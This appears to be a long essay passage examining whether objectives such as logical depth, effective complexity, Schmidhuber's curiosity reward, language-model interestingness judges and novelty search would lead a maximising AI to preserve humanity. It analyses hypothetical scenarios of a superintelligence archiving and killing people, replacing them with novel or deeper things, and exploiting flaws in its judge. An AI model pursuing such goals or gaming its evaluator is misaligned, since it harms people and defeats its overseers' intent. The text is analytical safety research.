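The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd tried another way of excluding both noise and simple order. They split the description of an object into its regularities and its random features, and counted only the regularities. In the string 110000111100, for example, the pairing of digits is a regularity, while the choice of digit for each pair is random.

To decide which is which, one looks for a good theory of the string. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, define this precisely. A theory is a probability distribution E over strings. It has a length K(E), which is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and an entropy H(E), which measures how much it leaves to chance. A good theory of a string *x* has to meet two conditions:

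- *x* is a typical result of E, so its probability is not much below 2^(−H(E));
- K(E) + H(E) is at most K(x) + Δ, where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *x* and Δ is a small allowance.

The effective complexity of *x* is the length of the shortest good theory of *x*. For a million coin flips, "any string of a million digits, all equally likely" is a good theory. Writing it down takes little more than specifying the number of digits, so the effective complexity is about 20 bits.

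Ay and his co-authors prove that some strings, called "non-stochastic", have an effective complexity close to their full length. These strings are untypical of every simple set that contains them. They are also extremely deep, meaning that they take a very long time to compute from a near-shortest program. Leaving aside some badly behaved strings, once a string's effective complexity passes roughly the logarithm of its length, this time exceeds even *n* to the power *n* to the power *n* and so on, with *n* copies of *n* in all, where *n* is the length of the string's shortest program.

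The three measures rank four strings, each a million digits long, quite differently.

| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010101… | very low | very low | very low |
| Coin flips | about a million bits | very low | about 20 bits |
| Answers to hard puzzles | very low | high | very low |
| Non-stochastic string | close to a million bits | astronomical | close to a million bits |

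No AI is going to build the string in the last row. Aaronson and colleagues report that the only known way to get a string with high *sophistication*, a measure closely related to effective complexity, is a rather exotic proof technique. Anything that a short program with some randomness produces will almost certainly score low, because "a typical output of this program" is already a good description of it. They conclude that sophistication "never becomes large" for a cup of coffee or other physical systems.

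If the laws of physics and the early universe have a short description, and people are typical of what these produce on a planet like this one, then "a typical product of these laws in these conditions" is a good theory of a person. All the accidents of evolution and upbringing count as chance, just as the coin flips do. A person, a bath and a chip full of puzzle answers would then all score near the bottom on this measure, and a maximiser would choose between them on a difference of a few bits.

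Changing the measure can make people score higher. Aaronson and his co-authors point out that their argument no longer applies if the theories have to run within a time limit. Ay and his co-authors let a scientist declare some properties of an object important, so that a theory has to explain them and can't leave them to chance. This rules out some short theories and can raise the score. An AI's designers could declare a person's face and memories important, but the high score would then come from the designers' choice, as it would with a similarity matrix written to favour people.

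### An ethics that makes depth valuable

Logical depth is the measure on which people do best, and Vidal and Delahaye build an ethics on it in *Universal Ethics*. They want principles that any agent could use, including a robot or an extraterrestrial. They argue that people value living things, symphonies and scientific theories for the long computation behind them, which they call organised complexity and measure by logical depth. One of their examples, the first million digits of π, isn't deep, because a laptop can now calculate them in about a second. They derive three duties: to preserve organised complexity, to augment it, and to promote *recursively* whatever preserves and augments it. A composer who writes a piece augments it, someone who founds a music library promotes it, and someone who supports a government that funds libraries promotes it at one remove.

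Under Vidal and Delahaye's theory, killing or injuring a human being is bad because every person is a unique product of genes, learning and experience and has a very high logical depth. They also want extra care for endangered species, since nobody could recover their complexity after extinction.

How bad a killing is depends on how one adds up depth across the parts of the world. Vidal and Delahaye describe five possible goals:

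- *global*: maximise the depth of everything taken together as one object;
- *additive*: maximise the sum of the depths of the parts;
- *egalitarian*: maximise the depth of the shallowest part;
- *elitist*: maximise the depth of the deepest part;
- *Nashian*, after the mathematician John Nash: maximise the product of the depths.

Two identical books in a library have about the same global depth as one, because a program that has produced the first can copy it to make the second. Vidal and Delahaye accept that destroying a few spare copies may not be so bad under the global goal.

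People share nearly all of their history. Suppose, for simplicity, that depth is the number of years behind an object, and that everyone has four billion years of evolution in common and forty years of their own. Under the additive goal, one person adds 4,000,000,040. Under the global goal, the same person adds only 40 as long as other people survive, about a hundred-millionth as much. Bennett makes a similar point about bacteria. Adding the first bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrient greatly increases the flask's organised complexity, but the millions that grow from it add very little.

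The additive goal counts each person in full, which makes it look much safer, but it also counts every copy of everything else in full. Bennett notes that an object can change greatly in size and keep its depth, as long as the evidence of its history survives. A complete digital scan of a person should therefore be about as deep as the person. If the scan fitted on a one-gram chip, 70 kilograms of matter would make 70,000 copies, each counting as much as the original. Under the elitist goal, people would count for nothing once something deeper existed. Under the egalitarian goal, if people were the shallowest part of the world, the AI could raise the score only by making them deeper or getting rid of them.

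Vidal and Delahaye decline to choose between the five, saying that each has arguments in its favour and that any theory of value faces the same choice, including one based on happiness. The comparison with happiness is only partly fair, because two people can be happy in exactly the same way without either one's happiness making the other's redundant. A theory of happiness therefore has no obvious reason to discount the second person, whereas depth discounts the second person because they take so little extra computing.

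The duty to preserve, which a maximiser of total depth lacks, might still protect people, but it isn't absolute. In discussing how to treat a murderer, Vidal and Delahaye say that preserving can sometimes matter less than augmenting or promoting. They also suggest that losing an old structure is less serious if its function survives, as when better telescopes replaced Galileo's, and that good management means deleting data that is easy to rebuild, such as printed tables of prime numbers. An AI with a scan of everyone might decide that people are easy to rebuild too. When a strict reading of the theory would value a genius above an average person, Vidal and Delahaye appeal to equal rights and democracy, which would protect people but don't follow from logical depth.

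### Depth relative to human history

In 2014 a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the risks of AI, tried to make logical depth a safe goal for AI by measuring it relative to human history. The post, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, followed a Berkeley talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It is about what goal to give a "supercontroller", a machine that is extremely effective at optimising one function. The contributor recognised that maximising plain logical depth would be disastrous, because the machine might chop people up and turn them into better computers.

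The proposal uses *relative* depth. Let *u* be a description of the universe at some future time and *h* a description of humanity now, with its DNA, brains, culture and records. D(u) is the depth of *u*, and D(u/h) is the time a computer needs to compute *u* if it already has *h*. Having *h* should save a lot of time if the future universe grew out of human history, and none if it has nothing to do with people.

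The first formula was

f = D(u/h) / D(u)

The proposer meant it to favour a deep future that builds on what humanity has already computed, and to penalise computing that ignores humanity. In the discussion under the post, the proposer replaced it with

g = (D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u)

which was meant to give credit for the depth humanity has already reached, so that a machine that abandoned human history would be wasting it. The proposer then suspected another mistake and suggested a third formula. A follow-up post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, defends it:

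g = D(u) − D(u/h)

This measure is the amount of work that knowing about humanity saves. It was meant to select futures in which humanity is responsible for as much of the depth as possible.

Some invented numbers illustrate what went wrong with the first two. Suppose D(h) is 400. If people carry on, the future has a depth of 1,000, and knowing *h* reduces the work to 600. If machines unrelated to people replace them, the work is 1,000 with or without *h*. A bare rock takes 10 either way. If the same machines keep a complete archive of humanity but no living people, the depth is 1,400, and knowing *h* reduces the work by the 400 that went into the archive.

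| Future | f | First g | Final g |
|---|---|---|---|
| People carry on | 0.60 | 1.0 | 400 |
| Unrelated machines | 1.00 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Bare rock | 1.00 | 41.0 | 0 |
| Machines with a human archive | 0.71 | 1.0 | 400 |

The first formula ranks futures backwards. D(u/h) is largest when *h* is no help, so a future that draws nothing from humanity gets the highest possible score. The second formula has the same fault and also rewards shallow futures, because they make the denominator small. A machine using it would strongly prefer Musk's rocks to people. The final formula ranks people above rocks and unrelated machines, but it gives the archive the same score as the people.

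### Which objections survive

A commenter, Manfred, asked why a deep future should contain humans, and why the machine shouldn't overwrite a human brain with "a SAT-solver", a program that solves logic puzzles like those in the deep string above. The proposer answered that this would lower the score by raising D(u), which is in the denominator of *f*. This answer doesn't work, because the puzzles raise D(u/h) by about as much. It works better for the final formula, where the two increases cancel and the machine gains nothing by solving puzzles. But the machine would also lose nothing by overwriting the brain if it had stored a copy first.

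Another objection was that the machine might scan everyone's brain, lock the data in a secure building, kill everyone and start anew. The proposer replied that starting anew would throw away the computing humanity had already done. This doesn't answer the objection, because the machine keeps the scans in this scenario. The proposer also partly accepted the objection, comparing a plan that kept humanity safe until later with freezing sick people until doctors can cure them, and wrote, "I think that still qualifies as maintaining human existence."

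Under the second post, a commenter imagined the machine putting some humans in stasis pods and then superheating the moon to raise D(u). The proposer correctly answered that heat adds entropy, not depth, but then suggested a better version of the objection, in which the machine freezes humanity and covers everything else in fractal grey goo (swarms of tiny self-copying machines, arranged in an endlessly detailed pattern). The proposer estimated that D(u/h) would then be about D(u) − D(h), which makes *g* about D(h).

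That appears to be the most *g* can ever be. In the first discussion, the proposer gave a rough rule that knowing something can't save more work than it took to produce. If so, D(u) − D(u/h) can't exceed D(h), which is fixed on the day the designers set the goal. A perfect archive would reach that limit at once, so ten thousand more years of human life would add nothing to the score, and living people would take up matter that the machine could use to protect the archive.

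Another commenter thought the machine would run *h* through a scrambling function repeatedly, as security software does to a password, and fill the universe with the output. Someone who had *h* could reproduce the result more easily than someone who didn't, even though nothing recognisably human was left in it. The proposer wasn't convinced, because the outcome depends on whether the scrambled data counts as random. The rough limit partly supports the proposer, since scrambling *h* shouldn't score higher than storing it. But it might score just as high, and the formula gives the machine no reason to prefer living people.

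The machine might also keep people and treat them badly. Manfred described a world in which people serve as parts of an enormous computer, as if trained to pass symbols along by hand. The proposer contrasted this with a "Montessori World" where everyone makes ever more elaborate art about being human, and argued that only the art would draw its depth from humanity. Manfred saw no reason to expect a predictable difference in depth between the two. Another commenter feared that people might produce the most depth when in pain, because pain makes them think frantically. The proposer partly conceded the point, saying that the formula was meant to prevent extinction, not to create a utopia.

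The same commenter complained that the formula couldn't distinguish a future in which someone stubs a toe from one in which they don't. The proposer thought this missed the point, since humanity survives stubbed toes all the time. The commenter made the good reply that a goal only has to rank two outcomes correctly to avoid a stubbed toe, but has to rank humanity above every alternative "that a powerful creative intelligence might come up with" to preserve it. The final *g* ranks humanity above rocks and unrelated machines, but not above an archive.

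The most practical objection was that the proposal depends almost entirely on *h*. A reader asked why designers who could describe humanity well enough to put it into the formula shouldn't just tell the machine never to let *h* cease to exist. The proposer conceded that if "keep humanity alive" were easy to program, the derivation might be unnecessary, but hoped it would be easier to record everything that might matter about people than to define what makes them human. Perhaps it would, but a machine could keep such a record without keeping the people. The proposer was even willing to let the machine move human brains onto "more efficient architecture".

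The first post says it might help to keep replacing *h* with a newer description as history goes on. D(h) would then grow, and the machine would have a reason to keep human history going. In response to Manfred's objection, the proposer said that a machine speeding up that history would probably involve "humans or lots of simulations of humans". If the simulations needed less matter and energy than the people, a maximiser would run the simulations.

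## Interestingness depends on the observer and wears off

Interest depends on the observer and can wear off, whereas diversity and complexity measures give an object or a collection the same score whoever is looking at it. A crossword can hold someone's attention all morning and no longer interest them once they have solved it, although the clues are the same. Musk hopes that an AI would find people interesting, so it matters how long that interest would last.

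In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber sets out a formal theory of what makes something interesting to a learner. He means it to apply to both people and machines.

### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's learner keeps a complete record of everything it has observed and done. One part of it, the compressor, looks for regularities that would let it store the record in fewer bits. (Prediction helps here, since a program that can predict most of a record needs to store only its mistakes.) Another part, the controller, chooses what to do next, and it gets a reward whenever the compressor improves:

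reward = bits the old compressor needs for the record − bits the new compressor needs for the same record

Both compressors have to work on the same record. If only the new one had to cover the latest observations, an improving learner could seem to be getting worse just because the record had grown.

Suppose a learner watches a lighthouse for 1,000 seconds, writing 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark. At first it stores each second separately, which takes 1,000 bits. It then notices that the lamp is lit only a tenth of the time, and a code that uses this fact needs about 469 bits. Finally it works out that the lamp flashes every tenth second. That rule reproduces the whole record and might take 40 bits to write down. The table compares this record with one of 1,000 coin flips.

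| Stage | Bits for the lighthouse | Reward | Bits for the coin flips | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | – |
| After some study | 469 | 531 | 1,000 | 0 |
| After more study | 40 | 429 | 1,000 | 0 |
| From then on | 40 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The lighthouse yields a total reward of 960 and then no more. Another night of watching would lengthen the record, but the rule already covers the new flashes, so the compression would not improve. No compressor can shrink a record below its Kolmogorov complexity, so any finished record can yield only a limited reward.

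Schmidhuber calls a thing beautiful to an observer who can encode it in few bits, and interesting while the number of bits that observer needs is falling. So the lighthouse is most beautiful to an observer who has learned to encode it in as few bits as they can, and by then it no longer interests them because the number has stopped falling.

He explains jokes the same way in *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*. One of his examples is the joke that four big F's drive every organism: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The reader expects another F, so "mating" takes extra bits to store until the reader sees how it fits. The fun is the bits saved at that moment, and someone who hears the joke again saves none.

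### Surprise and the noisy TV

The learner gets no reward for the coin flips because no rule will ever shorten their description. If the reward were for surprise, a million flips would bring a million bits of reward, because a fair coin gives one bit of surprise per flip however long the learner watches. The lighthouse would bring no reward once the learner knew the rule.

Schmidhuber's first curious system, from 1990, had this flaw. Its reward was proportional to its predictor's errors. This assumed that a predictor with large errors would go on to improve, an assumption he later called optimistic. In 1991 he changed the reward to the predictor's improvement.

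Other researchers kept using prediction error, partly because it was easy to run at a large scale. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, mostly with no reward except prediction error. The agents never saw the score, but with one way of encoding the screen they beat random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent found 11 levels. The agents learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times.

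Burda and colleagues then built a version of an old thought experiment, the noisy TV problem. An agent starts in the first room of a nine-room maze and gets a reward for reaching the last. Without curiosity, agents never found the goal, but with it they typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. Even a perfect predictor can't predict which channel will come next, so the television never stops being surprising. Adding it slowed learning drastically, although some agents still came to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran for long enough.

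*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes several remedies besides Schmidhuber's. An agent can predict only the features of a scene that its own actions affect, but a television with a remote control defeats this, as the maze showed. An agent can also be rewarded for visiting places it has rarely been, which works well in small grid worlds but is hard when there are too many states to count. The paper's own method estimates how much of the prediction error comes from randomness that learning can't remove. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) describes an agent that represents neighbouring frames as nearly the same, so that random pictures average out into something easy to predict.

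A superintelligence is unlikely to get stuck forever on a source of random novelty, but fixing that flaw in the reward doesn't help humans much. Under the old reward, an AI could easily replace people with static. Schmidhuber's reward removes the incentive to produce static, but it also gives the AI no reason to keep people once it has learned what it can from them.

### How long people would stay interesting

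How much reward a curious AI could get from people depends on what it already knows and how fast it learns. Schmidhuber compares this to choosing a song. Few listeners want one they have just heard ten times in a row, or one so strange that they can't find any pattern in it. Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music appeals more to people who have studied its principles. Schmidhuber concludes that no mix of the expected and the unexpected is ideal for everyone. A superintelligence would find patterns in people that people miss, which would make humanity more rewarding at first, but it would also finish learning those patterns sooner.

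Suppose an AI gets 1,000 units of interestingness from studying humanity in the first year, and half the previous year's amount each year after that, because there is less left to learn. The same matter and energy could support something else that provides 10 units every year. Humanity provides more than that through the seventh year, when the AI gets 15.6 units from it. In the eighth year the AI would get only 7.8, so a maximiser would replace humanity.

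So premise 2 of the replacement argument is easier to satisfy here than with a fixed measure. The replacement only has to be more interesting than what the AI still has to learn about humans, even if it is less interesting than humans were when the AI first met them.

The AI could also lose interest in people well before it understood them completely. Schmidhuber writes that his learner will get bored with a thing if making it compressible takes more effort than doing the same for something else. The earlier point about the opportunity cost of land therefore applies to study too.

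A defender of humans could reply that interest in whatever the AI built would wear off too, perhaps faster, since the AI would already know the design and it never had the plans for humans. That is a fair point against a static structure, but knowing how to build something isn't the same as knowing what it will do. The rules of chess fit on a page, and people have been learning from the games for centuries. The AI could also take its creation apart and build another each time the interest wore off. Humans would then be safe only if they kept producing patterns that the AI hadn't learned to predict.

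### Schmidhuber's forecast

Schmidhuber predicts in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode that AIs smarter than people will be curious scientists. At first they will be "fascinated by life" and by their own origins in human civilisation, and will want to understand both completely. "Once they understand it, they lose interest," he says, as anybody does with things they understand. Other AIs will then be their most interesting sources of information. He finds this reassuring because in the long run it seems to offer people "some sort of protection through lack of interest".

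Humans would be safer in some ways if the AI lost interest in them. Alexander worried that a curious AI might make half the population suffer as a control group, but an AI with nothing more to learn about people would have no experiments left to run on them.

A lack of hostility wouldn't protect humans from an AI that needed their matter. People usually break up a finished jigsaw because they want the table for the next one, even if they like the picture. If the AI maximises interest and humans no longer provide any, it loses nothing by removing them, and any other use of their atoms that produced even a little interest would be better.

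Schmidhuber describes such a use almost immediately afterwards. He says AIs need matter and energy to compute and to build more robots, and he finds it inconceivable that they won't expand. He imagines trillions of different types of AI that compete with each other and eventually fill the visible universe. As he points out, most of the resources lie away from Earth, so the AIs might not begin here. But a lack of interest in people explains only why AIs wouldn't seek them out, not why an expansion on that scale would avoid one inhabited planet.

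Musk and Schmidhuber both expect curious AIs to leave people in peace, but for opposite reasons. Musk expects an AI to watch people as people watch chimpanzees in a reserve, which would give it a reason to maintain the reserve. Schmidhuber expects the AI to stop watching, which would remove Musk's reason for it to keep people.

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that a superintelligence would have no such fascination to begin with. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of their book's website, they argue that it could investigate the world without any drive to do so, by estimating how useful each piece of information is likely to be. Their example is an AI that wants to consume tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years and an entire galaxy trying every plausible kind, then stop exploring and turn the remaining galaxies into the best one. An AI that studied people this way would stop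 when learning more about them was no longer worth the effort, however much was left to learn.

They add that even an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace that drive with this more efficient calculation. That seems right if curiosity serves some other goal. But an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have reason to keep the drive. They give the reason themselves when they discuss an AI that wants only titanium cubes, which refuses to switch to wanting happiness because there would then be fewer cubes.

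### Letting a language model judge

Schmidhuber's reward takes no account of what people find interesting. One possible repair is to ask a model that has learned from human writing.

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) trained agents on many tasks in a simulated world. Rewarding learning progress works fairly well, but an agent can keep making progress on trivial variations, such as arranging the cutlery slightly differently each time. The researchers therefore told a language model which tasks the agent could already do and asked which others people would find interesting to learn next. They multiplied the weight of every task the model labelled boring by 0.001, so the agent hardly ever practised it.

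One of their test worlds was Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They took 15 tasks they considered interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting wood several times, and 1,023 that were too hard for the agent. In a simulated kitchen, where the number of possible tasks is unlimited, the language model GPT-4 made up new tasks.

| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Crafter tasks learned | Of the 15 interesting ones | Kitchen tasks learned |
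|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 2 |
| By learning progress and a language model | 82 | 14 | 13 |

These are large improvements, but the Crafter result says little about subtle judgements of interest. The researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were mere repeats. (In further tests they were combinations or rewordings.)

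Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, went further and had language models write each new task and its simulated world as code. A second judge then compared the task with the most similar ones in an archive and discarded it if it wasn't interestingly new. In one short run, a simulated robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1. In longer runs without robot training, the system produced a significantly wider range of tasks than versions without the archive or without the models of interestingness. Fifty people judged whether the robot had completed its tasks and agreed with the system 72.7% of the time, but the researchers relied on a language model to judge whether the tasks were interesting.

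People could still become boring to this kind of judge, because it evaluates a candidate by what it adds to the archive. Faldor and colleagues give the example of kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions, which an agent can learn but which isn't a meaningful new task. If the archive already described 8 billion people, the judge might rate one more person as much the same.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that if developers trained a program to invent tasks that any such judge rated as interesting, the ratings might eventually stop being a good indicator of what is interesting. Their own agents used the judge only to choose what to practise, whereas a maximiser would search everything it could build for whatever got the highest rating, including things that exploited the judge's mistakes.

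### How well the judges match people

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people to rate how interesting they found maths problems, and compared their ratings with those of 12 language models. The models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the researchers split the people into two groups, one group's ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so by this test the best models predicted average human ratings about as well as other people did.

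The models did less well on other tests. People disagreed a lot, and most models failed to reproduce that spread of opinion. The models also tended to treat interestingness and difficulty as nearly the same thing, which people didn't. In a separate survey, 48 contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad varied widely in what they thought made a problem interesting. Most models, when asked about each reason 50 times, gave only one or two different answers.

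The models did worst on AI-written problems. The best model's ratings accounted for only about 11% of the variation in human ratings of these problems, which could be due to chance. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But this test is the most relevant to the replacement argument, because a maximiser would use its judge mainly on things an AI had designed.

Agreement about what is interesting can also mean very little. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) describes a test in which people and models, including GPT-4o, said whether individual images were interesting. They mostly agreed, but largely because they said yes to almost everything. A maximiser needs to know whether humans or their possible replacements are more interesting, and a judge that finds everything interesting gives it no basis for choosing.

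Tests of newer models offer only indirect evidence on this. Hong (2026) tested six recent models on real work from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's collection of such tasks includes planning research projects, and a good plan takes some sense of which questions are worth asking. But a model could fall short for many reasons besides poor taste.

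In the replacement argument, an AI also has to compare humans with something it could make itself. If the AI had any bias towards its own work, it would lean towards the replacement.

### Human taste without humans

Suppose developers built an impartial judge that matched human taste exactly. It would have learned from what people choose to write about, which includes murders, shipwrecks, royal weddings and dragons, but only occasionally household chores. It would give high scores to whatever people would enjoy looking at or reading about. That would include some people, but mostly unusual people in eventful situations. Alexander's lizard-people would score highly too, judging by the novels and films that people buy.

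The score would come from a stored model of human taste, which can rate a spectacle whether or not anyone is there to see it. An AI could therefore remove all the people and still score well by filling the Earth with things they would have loved.

Zhang and colleagues suggest refining the judge with fresh human ratings. This would require some humans, but not many, and a maximiser would prefer people who readily give high ratings.

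The judge might also not rate a world without people as interesting. Zhang and colleagues include "worthwhile" in their meaning of "interesting", and a model trained on a great deal of human writing could well judge that killing everyone was a terrible waste. People would then survive because the AI judged that they mattered, whether or not it rated them as interesting, and premise 1 would be false.

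## What novelty search produces when difference is the only reward

Scoring novelty requires only a record of earlier things and a way to measure how far a new thing is from them. Lehman and Stanley (2011) describe novelty search in *Abandoning Objectives*. The algorithm, which they first published in 2008, rewards only novelty. Researchers have run it many times since, so this part of the replacement argument can draw on experiments as well as formulas.

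### How the score works

Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of candidate designs, picks the best, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats this for many generations. In most such algorithms "best" means closest to a goal, but here it means least like anything the algorithm has already tried. Each generation has five steps:

1. Run every candidate and record what it did as a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers such as the coordinates where a robot stopped.
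2. Find the candidate's *k* nearest neighbours, which are the *k* others with the closest descriptors. Look in the current population and in the archive, a store of earlier candidates.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from those neighbours.
4. Breed the next generation from the top scorers.
5. Put some of the new candidates in the archive.

As a formula, the score of a candidate *x* with neighbours x₁ to xₖ is

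novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, xᵢ)

*Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) still uses Lehman and Stanley's novelty formula and their rule of archiving any new candidate that scores above a fixed threshold.

Suppose the descriptor is a single number, *k* is 3, and the archive holds candidates at 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A new candidate at 0.1 is 0.1, 0 and 0.1 away from them, so it scores the average, 0.07. A candidate at 5 is 5, 4.9 and 4.8 away, so it scores 4.9, about 70 times as much. Neither score depends on whether the candidate works or whether anybody would want it.

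The high score doesn't last. The table shows what happens to a candidate at 5 as the archive fills up around it.

| Archive | Score of a candidate at 5 |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 4.90 |
| the same, plus 5 | 3.23 |
| the same, plus 5 and 4.9 | 1.63 |
| the same, plus 5, 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.07 |

The candidates in the first and last rows are identical. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) uses novelty as the only reward for simulated groups of robots. It notes that the same design always scores higher in an earlier generation than in a later one.

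Schmidhuber's curious learner also stops being rewarded for familiar things, but only once it has learned their patterns. Novelty search doesn't require this learning. If its archive already held a few thousand people, one more person would score almost nothing, however little the AI knew about how people work.

### Robots that had to do something new

In their best-known experiment, Lehman and Stanley put a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had six sensors for nearby obstacles and four that showed the direction of the goal. A small neural network turned the readings into movements. The evolutionary algorithm started with simple networks, then altered them and added parts over the generations.

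One version of the algorithm rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal. Another, with the same settings, rewarded them for stopping where no robot had stopped before. A third chose parents at random. The robots navigated a medium maze and a hard one, both with dead ends that led towards the goal, and later a version of the hard maze without two of its outer walls.

| Maze | Runs of each version | Solved by novelty | Solved by closeness to the goal | Solved by random choice |
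|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls missing | 100 | 5 | 2 | – |

Even in the medium maze, novelty search was about three times as fast as goal-directed search, averaging 18,274 trials against 56,334. In the hard maze, a robot has to move well away from the goal before it can reach it. Goal-directed search kept breeding from robots in the dead ends because they were close to the goal in a straight line. Novelty search moved on from the dead ends once enough robots had stopped there.

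In the second experiment, a two-legged robot had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could. The only input to its network was whether each foot was touching the ground. The descriptor recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second, so falling over in an unusual way could score as highly as walking. Once the search had found the limited number of ways to fall over, a robot had to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

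Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, and the robots from a search that rewarded distance walked 2.88 metres. The best walks were 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively. The networks from novelty search were also simpler, with about a third as many connections.

These results give premise 3 of the replacement argument some support, though testing a simulated robot takes far fewer resources than testing a real one. An AI could find capable new forms just by looking for differences, without aiming at any particular ability. Lehman and Stanley don't conclude that novelty search is better than having a goal. Novelty search does nothing to improve a solution once it has found one, for example, and later algorithms add a reward for performance.

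### The maze with missing walls

Lehman and Stanley suspected that novelty search had done well partly because the maze was closed. A robot that can't steer round corners soon runs out of new places to stop, so the search has to breed robots that can. To test this, they removed two outer walls from the hard maze so that robots could leave it for an unbounded empty plain. The success rate of novelty search fell from 39 runs in 40 to 5 in 100.

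Suppose the maze is 10 metres square and the score uses straight-line distance. No two points inside are more than about 14 metres apart, so a robot that stops inside can't score more than about 14 if its neighbours are inside too. A robot that stops 30 metres outside the maze scores at least 30 against the same neighbours, even if it has learned nothing about mazes. The next robot can score well by leaving in a slightly different direction.

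The search was still succeeding by its own measure, because it kept finding places where no robot had been. The goal-directed search succeeded only two times in 100, so the result didn't favour having a goal.

The open maze suggests what the replacement for humans might be like. Alexander's lizard-people would at least be interesting, but a novelty maximiser would have no reason to make anything so elaborate while easier differences were available. If its descriptor included position, it could move boulders to places that had never had them. That would still satisfy premise 2, as long as people were closer to the archive than the boulders were. It would also strengthen premise 5, because few people would think a planet of rearranged boulders was a good replacement for humanity.

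Novelty search can produce uninteresting results even in a closed maze. Lehman and Stanley note that the search can continue long after a robot has reached the goal, building ever more complex networks that steer robots to slightly different spots. They concede that a human observer would find the result "underwhelming", even though each network does something that no other does.

*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) connects this weakness with the noisy TV problem, because a search for novelty alone can count noise as something new. It cites a 2024 proposal that such a system should seek things that are both novel and learnable. That would rule out static and perhaps the boulders. But the reward from people would then run out as the AI learned about them, as Schmidhuber's reward does.

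### Novelty with a minimum standard

Natural evolution has produced orchids and octopuses, which are much more interesting than robots scattered over a plain. Lehman and Stanley suggest that this is because every lineage faces the same requirement to reproduce. Organisms can meet it in vastly different ways, so Lehman and Stanley see evolution partly as a search for new ways to reproduce.

In minimal-criteria novelty search, a candidate that fails a basic test gets no reward for being different. For the open maze, the test might be that the robot must stop inside the maze. Lehman and Stanley tried the method on two maze tasks in 2010, and it solved them more consistently than plain novelty search or a search aimed at the goal.

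The test constrains the search as the missing walls would have. Somebody has to add it because plain novelty search has no tendency to produce things that are alive, useful or even intact. It produces them only when a rule or the surroundings make it hard to be different in any other way.

A minimum standard might therefore rule out boulders, but it wouldn't necessarily protect people. If everything the AI makes had to be alive, people would meet the standard, but so would lizard-people and pond slime. The AI would then rank everything that passed by how different it was, and people would rank below any living thing that was further from the archive. A rule that the AI must not kill anyone would protect people much better. But then the rule would be keeping them alive, not their novelty, and premise 1 would be false.

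### An even spread, and the human share of it

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) say in *Novelty search* that, in the long run, the algorithm comes to resemble uniform random sampling of the behaviour space, the space of all possible descriptors. In the closed maze, the stopping places would end up spread evenly over the floor. Picking networks at random would not produce that spread, because many different networks may leave the robot stuck against the same wall.

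The model was checked against one classic experiment, which is not a proof, and *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) calls the claim a hypothesis. Wiegand's *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* reaches a similar conclusion for simplified versions of the algorithm. Their archives converge to an ε-net, a set of points that leaves no large gaps in the space and has no two members very close together.

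*Desperately Searching for Something* (Bowman and Grindrod, 2022) describes a net of 478 strings that covers all 65,536 possible strings of 16 binary digits. Every other string differs from at least one of the 478 in at most three places, so it was too similar to get its own entry. If an AI's archive worked like this and people were close together by its standards, a handful of people could represent all 8 billion.

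Neither result favours any region, including the one people occupy. Suppose people cover a tenth of the possible range on every feature in the descriptor. With two features, the human region is a tenth of a tenth of the space, so an even spread puts 1% of the candidates there. With six features the share is one in a million, and with ten it is one in ten billion. An AI that could tell things apart by more features would therefore tend to give people a smaller share, as long as each extra feature left plenty of room for things unlike them.

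If the space has no outer limit, the human share keeps falling, because any patch of fixed size becomes a smaller part of an archive that keeps spreading. Bowman and Grindrod grew an archive on an unlimited plane, and it kept spreading, although more slowly as it got bigger. It slowed because the algorithm picked parents from the whole archive, and more and more of them were in the interior, where their offspring were unlikely to be new.

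Novelty search wouldn't single people out for removal, because an even spread still includes the human region. That falls short of Musk's hope, though, because the archive in these experiments is only a set of records, and a maze robot's entry still counts after the robot stops running. As with logical depth, a stored record of humanity would count as much as living people.

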